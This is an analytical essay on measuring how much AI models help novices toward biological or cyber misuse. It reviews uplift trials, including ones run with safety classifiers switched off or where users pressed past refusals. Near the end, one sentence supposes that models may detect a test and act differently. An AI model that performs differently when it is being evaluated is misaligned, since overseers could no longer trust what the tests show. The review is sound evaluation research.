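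Much of the dispute is about one set of data from an aptitude test that the US Employment Service used. Hunter estimated a *k* of about 1.5 for it. A later analysis of the same data, with the 10% reduction, gives 1.16, and a newer set of about 38,000 people gives 1.06. With these estimates, an observed correlation of 0.25 would become 0.36, 0.29 or 0.26 respectively.

Later work has mostly supported lower estimates. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attributed some of the overcorrection to using national norms instead of recent local applicants. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) pooled 153 samples from this century and found an average correlation between ability and job performance of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. But Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of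 cognitive ability testing*, defended the continued use of the tests.

Sackett's central point seems right, since a correction is only as accurate as the *k* used to calculate it. It casts less doubt on corrected correlations in pilot selection than in most other fields, because air forces usually select trainees on the test itself and keep the scores of everyone who applied. Sackett and colleagues accept that heavy restriction is plausible in military training studies, and they had not yet re-examined how well ability tests predict success in training. A flight school should calculate *k* from its own applicants and publish the uncorrected correlation too.

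### Passing training and flying for a living

Almost all of these studies test whether scores predict success in training. That is a reasonable criterion for a flight school, which loses money and a place on the course when a trainee drops out. It is also convenient, because trainees fly the same aircraft and the school grades them all. After graduation they fly different aircraft for different employers, and Martinussen and colleagues note that comparable results are then hard to collect.

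Training success is an imperfect measure of flying ability, since some trainees leave because they fall ill or lose interest. It is a weaker measure of how well someone would do as an airline captain, who must also manage a crew and make decisions when the weather changes. A test could therefore predict who learns quickly to fly a training aircraft without predicting who becomes a good captain.

Personality tests give some reason to think the choice of criterion matters. Among 9,396 American candidates, correlations between five broad personality traits and results in primary training ranged from −0.06 to 0.03. In an early study of between 193 and 274 airline pilots, some traits correlated at 0.17 to 0.29 with pilots' average check results. Another study found that more agreeable and outgoing military aviators got better ratings from supervisors. Personality may matter more once a pilot works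 in a crew, but neither result shows that these pilots were safer, because supervisors may simply like agreeable people and examiners often disagree about how well a pilot has flown.

European rules adopted in 2018 require airlines to ensure that pilots have had a psychological assessment before they start flying passengers. The regulator's guidance covers personality and social skills as well as mental abilities. For the personality tests in particular, the requirement goes beyond what the evidence about job performance supports.

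Research on other occupations suggests why a test can predict performance in training and at work differently. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, from typical performance over months. They expect ability to predict maximum performance better. Instructors watch and grade nearly everything in flight training, so performance there is probably closer to maximum than it is in years of routine flying. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, similarly note that ability predicts how well people shoot a handgun better than it predicts their supervisors' overall ratings. They take this as a reason to doubt the ratings, and they may be right, but it also shows that a correlation with one outcome may not hold for another.

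### What a correlation of 0.36 is good for

A modest correlation is valuable to a school that has to choose a few trainees from many applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 300 places, 600 of the applicants would finish the course if admitted, and a test lasting a few hours correlates at 0.36 with training performance among all applicants. If the school picked at random, about 180 of its 300 trainees would finish. If it took the 300 highest scorers, about 228 would, assuming scores and performance are normally distributed. Failures would fall by 40%, from 120 to 72.

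With the same test, about 372 of the 700 applicants the school turned away would have finished the course, so more than half of the rejections would be mistakes. The school might accept this because it has only 300 places. A licensing board has no such limit, and if it used a test this weak to decide who was fit to practise, it would have to justify each mistaken rejection to the person it rejected.

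The US Department of Labor's guidelines, which Trent and Aguilar quote, call a correlation above 0.35 "very beneficial" and one between 0.21 and 0.35 "likely to be useful". Those labels make sense for an employer filling many jobs, but they don't mean that the score accurately predicts how one applicant will do, or that it predicts rarer and more serious outcomes than failing a course, such as fatal accidents.

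How much can be inferred about a trainee from a score also depends on where the score falls. In a simple model with the Air Force's pass rate and a correlation of 0.58 between scores and underlying performance, a trainee in the middle of the group has about an 88% chance of finishing, and one at the 60th percentile has about a 91% chance, so it would be hard to justify choosing between them on scores alone. A score in the bottom tenth is a much more serious warning, since 63% of the Air Force's lowest scorers failed.

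## What have AI uplift studies measured so far?

Researchers have run only a few trials of AI misuse uplift, the largest with about 150 people. These trials score people on proxy tasks and don't follow what they do later, whereas the US Air Force can check its selection tests against the training records of thousands of pilots. The trials' results also vary widely. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on a set of biology questions and problems, but made no clear difference to how many novices finished a long sequence of lab work.

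### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology. Its 153 participants had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no laboratory instruction. For each task, staff gave them a goal and left them to find a method. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with an inventory that included irrelevant supplies. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

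The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also reports the success rate for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
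| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only the result for growing cells came close to statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. But Hong and colleagues made several comparisons and did not adjust for the number. Excluding people who dropped out also loses some of the protection of randomization.

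Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%.

The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because only people who complete the early steps of a task can reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist. Still, the results as a whole suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit and make a very large benefit unlikely.

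### Why nine completions settle so little

When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues expected 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, more than twice the share they expected in the internet-only group. Because five people in the internet-only group completed them, at least 13 in the AI group would have had to do so for the difference to be statistically significant on the trial's test. Even if AI had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 73% chance of detecting the effect.

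The study plan's expected success rates for the internet group were 53% for growing cells, 58.5% for assembling DNA and 42% for producing the virus. The rate for growing cells was almost exactly as expected, but the actual rates for the other two tasks were 18% and 12%. Hong and colleagues say the work proved much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested.

A low success rate without AI isn't necessarily a problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a Los Alamos pilot study, recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that most people can manage leaves little room for AI to help. The trial lost power because almost everyone with AI failed too. If nobody in the internet group had completed the core tasks, five completions in the AI group would have been enough for a significant result.

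The main result also depended on a small number of capable people. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task. If success at the virus task had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks. Four did in one group and five in the other, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. If chance had put two or three of them in the other group, the main result would have looked quite different.

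### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
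| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, but the groups were so small that chance could explain the differences. The virologists did better on the relative effect of AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, close to the pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

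Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

When the forecasters then imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double their estimate, which suggests that they saw novices' laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

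### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the disappointing result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and which is hard to convey in text. Some of what participants told Hong and colleagues supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

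The results for the separate tasks don't fit this explanation well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful handling and skill at recognizing healthy ones. It didn't raise the success rate for assembling DNA, which includes a good deal of computer analysis. The trial's planners had expected the largest gain on that task.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the participants' AI transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They report that the models often gave wrong advice about the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most of the failures looked like poor technique. But many of the 56 had ordered several options, including the right one, and then used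 a wrong one. By the new count, only 29 people took a workable plan into the laboratory, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

Sixty people in the AI group ordered materials for the task. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the whole group, twice the actual rate. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed the bad advice or worked around it may also have been better in the laboratory. The figures cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether following a chatbot led to more planning mistakes than searching the internet.

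Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could show a larger effect. Only running one could confirm this, but their analysis is a good reason not to treat the first trial as proof that AI can't teach practical skills.

### Answering questions on a computer

Most uplift studies have scored written work, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. In 2024, OpenAI asked biology experts and students to write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, with and without GPT-4, and found small improvements that were not statistically significant. The same year, RAND had teams plan a biological attack on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past trials, reports that the RAND study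 had 15 teams and found no significant difference between those with AI and those with only the internet (*p* = 0.64).

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with newer models. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

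Their headline figure of 4.16, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds, although they describe it as novices becoming 4.16 times more accurate. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the original. The distinction matters even more when success is common. In the laboratory trial, AI raised success at growing cells from 55% to 69%, which is 1.25 times the rate but 1.8 times the odds. Comparing 4.16 directly with Hong's 1.42, a ratio of success rates, therefore exaggerates the difference between the two trials.

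The results for six of the eight question sets came from ten people without a science background. Each answered many questions, alternating between working with AI and without it, and so served as their own comparison. This is an efficient way to detect an effect, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task.

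On two difficult virology tests, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet, by 28% to 22% and by 41% to 31%. But on most sets of questions, the AI did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49%, experts 33%, and novices with AI 25%. The novices must often have failed to get the right answer from the AI or rejected it when they got it. Their scores therefore partly reflect their skill at using the AI, which could improve with practice even if the models stayed the same.

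One apparent exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found some of the questions in full online, which makes this result less convincing.

AI gave no advantage on a long virology design problem, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had left out part of the instructions by mistake, and the models sometimes refused to answer. Another important part of the explanation is probably that the study gave every participant the key scientific paper. If AI helps people mainly by finding the right source, a study that supplies the source will measure little uplift.

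### Plans written by biologists

Anthropic has run uplift trials as part of its safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In the comparison of past trials, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group without AI, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. With groups that small, one or two unusually strong or weak plans could shift either ratio substantially.

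For its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran one trial on writing a virology protocol and another on planning a biological catastrophe. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the results. They are more like the people who might be able to carry out such a plan than undergraduates are.

*Section 2* of the same summary reports that biologists using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and that none of them produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophe trial, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credible enough to carry out.

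The difference between 4.3 and 6.6 errors is between two models, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps beyond the internet alone. It may also be partly noise. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 errors, so the count did not fall steadily as the models improved.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a study with a shorter practical task in 2025. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people in the AI group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the other group. Even if AI made no difference, the AI group would lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance.

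Participants who got stuck could ask an expert for help and try again, which makes the later results harder to interpret. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The pilot's report gives a total of three successes among the five without AI, but it describes only two, one on the first attempt and one on the second.

The pilot was more useful for seeing how people worked with AI. An early version let participants talk to ChatGPT and show it video, but they found this distracting and went back to text. The AI also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The Los Alamos team concluded that uplift studies should concentrate on recording such details, because people vary too much and trials are too small for statistical tests to be worthwhile. The team is right about trials of ten people, but these details can't show how much difference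 AI makes overall, which governments and AI companies also need to know.

### Cyberattacks in a test environment

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, three simulated attacks to work through from start to finish. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

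AI made little clear difference to how many people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping novices get started, through basic skills, motivation or both, rather than helping them at every stage.

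Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Because the comparison includes only finishers, the two groups may not be alike despite randomization. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, the figure would understate how much time AI saved.

In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three further messages. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of AI users showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers off. The RAND trial therefore comes closer to measuring what an ordinary user could get from a model, while the laboratory trial comes closer to measuring what the model itself can do.

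### Does AI help less with practical work?

| Trial | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and problems on a computer | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 novices | Three days of laboratory work | 3 of 5 succeeded at first with AI, 1 of 5 without |
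| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Simulated cyberattacks | Little clear effect on finishing an attack |
| Anthropic, 2026 | PhD-level biologists | Written virology protocol | 4.3 critical errors with the newer model, 6.6 with an older one |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares the first two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with analysis on a computer than with laboratory work. That is plausible, because an AI can answer a written question by itself but can't handle lab equipment.

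The cyber trial complicates this explanation because its results look more like the laboratory trial's, even though it took place entirely on a computer. Participants in both trials had to complete a long series of steps, and success mainly meant reaching the end, whereas most of Zhang's questions didn't depend on one another. The length of the task may matter as much as whether it involves practical work, and these trials can't separate the two effects.

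In principle, the effect of AI should compound over a long task. If AI raised the chance of success at each of three independent stages by a quarter, the share of people who completed all three would nearly double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). But if hardly anyone gets past one of the stages, too few people finish for a trial to detect even a doubling. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on these bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

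Results also depend on how the task is scored. A written plan can earn marks for every sound section, but a laboratory sequence scored only on completion gives no credit to someone who fails at the last step. When Hong and colleagues counted intermediate steps, the AI group was ahead almost throughout. Graders of written plans can also have to choose between partial credit and completion. Anthropic's biologists, for example, made fewer errors with the newer model but still produced no complete protocol.

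### The models have moved on

The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and the newest Claude model available to them, Opus 4.1, only for the final week. By November 2026, Anthropic had released a model that designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

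Findings about AI models generally don't last long. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, 34% had weakened, and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the findings that no longer held described mistakes that newer models don't make, such as inventing references. The bad advice that held back the DNA task seems to be the same kind of mistake.

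Developers' judgements have changed too. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause harm. None of the trials described here tested such groups. The novices in the laboratory trial worked alone, and Anthropic's biologists had no weapons expertise.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the laboratory trial, recommends running new trials every six months, because long studies can't keep up with commercial releases. It also recommends pilot trials with experts, and says the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well, not cost. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. That forecast may be too low if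 the SecureBio and RAND analysis is right about how much the models' advice has improved.

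## What validity evidence could a simulated misuse task offer?

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model and wants to know whether it would help people with little training make a biological weapon. Investigators recruit 200 novices and randomly give half of them the model and the internet, and the other half the internet alone. For eight weeks, everyone works on the same five harmless laboratory tasks. If the model raises the success rate by less than an agreed amount, the company will release it with its ordinary safeguards. Otherwise, the company will strengthen the safeguards before release.

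This hypothetical trial resembles the one by Hong and colleagues, except that a release decision depends on the result. In their interpretation-use argument, the investigators would have to explain why the result should settle that decision.

### The argument behind the trial

| Inference | What the company has to assume | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Assessors record success correctly, by the same standard in both groups | AI may improve how work looks more than how well it works |
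| Generalization | The difference between the groups would be similar with other tasks of this kind, other laboratories and similar models | The trial has five tasks, one laboratory and one model |
| Extrapolation | The difference is close to the model's effect on people who want to cause harm and must complete the whole project | Nobody can study those people, and the trial leaves out some steps |
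| Decision | The agreed amount separates acceptable from unacceptable risk | Researchers disagree about where to set it |

Researchers have begun to apply Kane's ideas to tests of AI models themselves. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, used the four inferences to audit its scale of model capability. The scoring inference failed, because six of the ten tests that anchor the scale seemed to work differently for different models. Extrapolation passed, because capability on the scale tracked two outside measures. By Kane's standard, passing on extrapolation can't make up for failing on scoring. An uplift trial is likely to have the opposite problem, with good scoring and weak extrapolation.

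*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which adapts Kane's method to machine learning, points out that more general conclusions need more evidence. The trial could easily support the claim that this model gives Boston undergraduates little help with these five tasks in a well-equipped laboratory. The company needs a broader claim to make its decision, but the trial falls far short of showing that the model is safe.

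### Scoring

Physical results are the strongest part of the argument. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a machine counted living cells and a sequencing service read the assembled DNA. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used AI. After the trial, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level. This may have affected both success rates, but the team didn't yet know which group was which, so it couldn't have chosen the change to favour one group.

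Participants, however, always know whether they have AI. People who expect AI to help may try harder, and people without it may lose heart. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and several discussed this problem. These changes in motivation distort an estimate of the model's technical contribution, but they belong in an estimate of the effect of giving people access to AI.

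Some participants may also break the rules. Four of the 76 people in Hong's internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI to study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that investigators could offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to cheating without penalty and investigators could exclude their data.

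Graded plans are weaker evidence because nobody tests whether they would work. The largest study of this kind is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), by Rahul Gupta and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. Its 527 "red teams", people playing attackers, wrote plans for fictional attacks, and 67 experts judged them. At least two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate rated each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model.

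Facilitators removed giveaway phrases such as "the LLM told me", but a chatbot's style is harder to remove. Investigators could test the blinding by asking graders to guess which plans had AI help. If the graders guessed well, fluent writing might have influenced their ratings.

The ratings give reason for caution because the two kinds of expert differed widely on the chance that a whole biological plan written with AI would cause mass casualties. The technical experts' estimates averaged 2.6%, and the operational experts' averaged 19.6%.

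The technical experts' ratings of chemical plans are also hard to believe. They gave AI-assisted plans an average chance of about 11% of releasing the agent and about 11% of causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every release would harm at least 100 people. In the historical database that Gupta and colleagues used, only 11 of the 214 chemical plots that reached the point of use (about 5%) harmed that many. Ratings with errors like these might still show which of two groups wrote better plans, but the percentages shouldn't be read as real chances of success.

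### Generalization

Adding participants doesn't make up for having few tasks. Suppose AI multiplies the success rate by 1.4 on a typical task, but the effect varies, falling within a factor of 1.5 of that figure on about two-thirds of tasks. With five tasks, even an unlimited number of participants would leave a plausible range of roughly 1.0 to 2.0 for the typical effect. Twenty tasks would narrow it to about 1.2 to 1.7. Hong and colleagues allowed for this variation when they estimated the effect on a new task, but they had to assume that the new task would resemble the five they had tested.

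A large set of tasks would be expensive for one team to develop. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that organisations build a shared library of tasks. Investigators could then draw different tasks for each trial and repeat some of them at several laboratories.

The model can also change during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests while the team was still designing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Companies could guarantee access to a fixed version, which would make clear what the trial had measured, but that version might be out of date by the time the results appeared.

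Testing several models at once would show whether the result depends on one of them. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of the people who ran it, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR. Most of this was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly straightforward once a team had recruited participants, though each extra group would still need enough people for a useful comparison.

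Until such trials exist, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, tasks, setting and AI. Its 33 guidelines are a sensible checklist for designing and reporting a trial, although following them would clarify the limits of the result rather than remove those limits.

### Extrapolation and the missing steps

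An uplift trial is meant to predict how many people who set out to cause harm would succeed with and without AI. Fatal air crashes are too rare to validate a pilot's simulator check, but investigators can study the ones that happen. The equivalent data for an uplift trial would come from real attacks, which everyone wants to prevent.

The participants also differ from potential attackers. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and excluded anyone who refused to follow the rules. Participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help by email. An attacker might work every night for a year and email a professor questions under a false pretext, but would also have to avoid getting caught.

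The trial left out some steps, including getting materials and setting up a laboratory. The effect of leaving out a step depends on how AI changes people's success at that step. Suppose people complete the measured steps 30% of the time without AI and 45% of the time with it, and those who succeed then face one unmeasured step.

| | Measured steps | Unmeasured step | Whole project | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
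| Without AI | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | |
| With AI, which doesn't affect the unmeasured step | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 1.5-fold |
| With AI, which also helps with the unmeasured step | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 4.5-fold |
| With AI, which makes the unmeasured step harder | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.75-fold |

The trial would report 1.5-fold uplift in all three cases with AI, but in the last, AI would reduce the attacker's chance of success, perhaps because the company noticed the conversations and alerted the police. Randomization doesn't correct this error, because neither group attempts the missing step.

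Comparing two groups cancels biases that affect both equally, such as unreliable incubators, but it doesn't remove a floor effect, which occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails. Suppose AI improves people's underlying skill by half a standard deviation. If 50% of people complete a task without AI, 69% would complete it with AI, and a trial with 75 people in each group would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference. If only 1% complete the task without AI, the same improvement would raise success to 3.4%, and the same trial would have about a 6% chance of detecting it.

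An attacker may also have several ways to reach the same goal. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Suppose two routes each offer a 3% chance of success, and the trial tests only the first. AI doesn't help with that route, but it raises the chance of success on the second to 12%. The trial would find no effect, even though an attacker who chose the second route would be four times as likely to succeed with AI.

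Investigators must therefore decide how the tasks fit together before interpreting the scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every AI test score depends on a theory of what it means to be capable, which the testers should state. Their examples include two models from educational testing, one in which a person needs every skill to succeed and another in which any one skill is enough. A weapons project probably combines them, with several possible routes and several necessary steps on each. If investigators publish a map of those routes and steps and mark the ones they tested, readers can see where the result depends on guesswork.

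### What could stand in for the real criterion?

Investigators could ask experienced biologists to do the same tasks under the same conditions. If the experts also failed, the task or the equipment would probably be at fault. If they succeeded, their results would give a scale for judging novices' gains. For example, if 80% of experts and 7% of novices completed the sequence, a rise to 20% among novices with AI would close about a sixth of the gap. This known-groups comparison has the usual weakness that experts differ from novices in many ways, and it can't show that the tasks cover the skills an attacker needs. Experts who have done similar projects from start to finish could help more with that by listing what the trial leaves out.

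*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether easier proxy tasks predict results on other safe tasks before using them to judge dangerous ones. Investigators would describe each task by features such as its complexity, the knowledge it requires and how long it takes, then calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would use a proxy to draw conclusions about less similar tasks only after it had predicted results on similar ones.

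This is the most promising substitute because it tests extrapolation directly, at least over a short distance. If AI's effect on performance in the cell-growing task predicted its effect on a longer harmless project, there would be more reason to trust the cell task. Extrapolating from the hardest safe task to the dangerous one would still rest on judgement.

Vaccaro and colleagues have so far only sketched the method, and its standards are unsettled. In their main text, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in results, which means a correlation above 0.5. But in the appendix they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation.

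In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues give a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of meeting the lower standard. The formula is 1/(1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59*S*)), where *S* is the similarity, so a task with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. They chose the numbers only for illustration, so the 88% is not evidence that the proxy works.

Replacing them with real data would take many trials. The method needs pairs of tasks, with an estimate of AI's effect on each task. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, investigators would need about 48 pairs to be reasonably sure that it was above 0.25. They could save money by giving the same participants several tasks, but errors in the individual estimates would increase the number of pairs needed.

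A benchmark, in which an AI model answers a fixed set of questions, is quick to repeat on each new model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then using a new model's scores to predict its uplift. Companies would run another trial with people only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a danger threshold.

There are too few comparable trials to do this yet, and their results are noisy. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies, a trial reported at the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift ratio of 2.1 for writing weapons-acquisition plans. A later trial of a similar task gave a ratio of 1.5 for the same model. A formula fitted to so few results would mostly reproduce their errors.

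Benchmark scores have also been a poor guide so far. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Yet models of that generation made no clear difference to how many novices completed the laboratory sequence. One reason, Hong and colleagues suggest, is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

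Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes the general problem of combining findings from separate studies. One study may show that a model answers experts' questions well, and another may show that people who follow good advice succeed in the laboratory. Both can be right without showing that the model helps novices, because the first study doesn't establish that novices get good advice. Replaying novices' real questions to new models and having experts check the answers would partly address this, but it wouldn't show whether novices could carry out the advice.

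**Documented cases.** Records of real plots are the only evidence here about people with harmful intent. The database used by Gupta and colleagues includes 89 biological plots whose planners apparently intended to release an agent. Twenty-three led to an attempt to use one, and four caused ten or more casualties. These records can show where attackers tend to fail and which steps are most important to include in a trial.

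Records of past plots provide little evidence about AI, because most of the plots predate capable chatbots. The records also omit failures that stayed secret, which probably makes the attackers look more successful than they were. If more people try to misuse AI, companies and police may be able to compare where those people get stuck with where trial participants do. A few cases could reveal a step that every trial had missed, but they couldn't provide a reliable estimate of uplift.

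### Do trials understate or overstate the danger?

People may get much better at using AI than trial participants were. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have commented on photographs of their cells. An industry researcher told Paskov and colleagues that someone new to AI might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of learning to use it. But participants in Hong and colleagues' trial who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so practice may matter less than these examples suggest.

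The estimate could also be too low because of who volunteers. METR (2026) found a similar problem in a trial with software developers. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so METR concluded that its estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low. In a laboratory trial, investigators choose the tasks, but people who depend on AI may not volunteer for eight weeks with an even chance of having to work without it. Models may also detect a test and perform differently than they would for a real attacker.

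Other features of the trial could make the danger look greater than it is. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers that an ordinary user would face. An attacker would also have no ready-made laboratory and would have to hide the work, so success would be rarer with or without AI, although the ratio between the two success rates might not change much.

The rules for the internet-only group could exaggerate the ratio itself. Members of that group could read online forums but not post questions, and the trial blocked messaging and email. Outside the trial, a person without AI could ask a stranger for help. If human advice can replace some of what AI provides, blocking that advice for both groups makes AI look more useful.

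Nobody yet has a good way to add up these effects. The METR post says that nobody knows whether such trials over- or underestimate what happens in the real world, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The reasons to expect an underestimate seem stronger for future users of the same model, because skill and tools tend to improve. For an isolated novice today, the well-stocked laboratory probably makes success look too easy.

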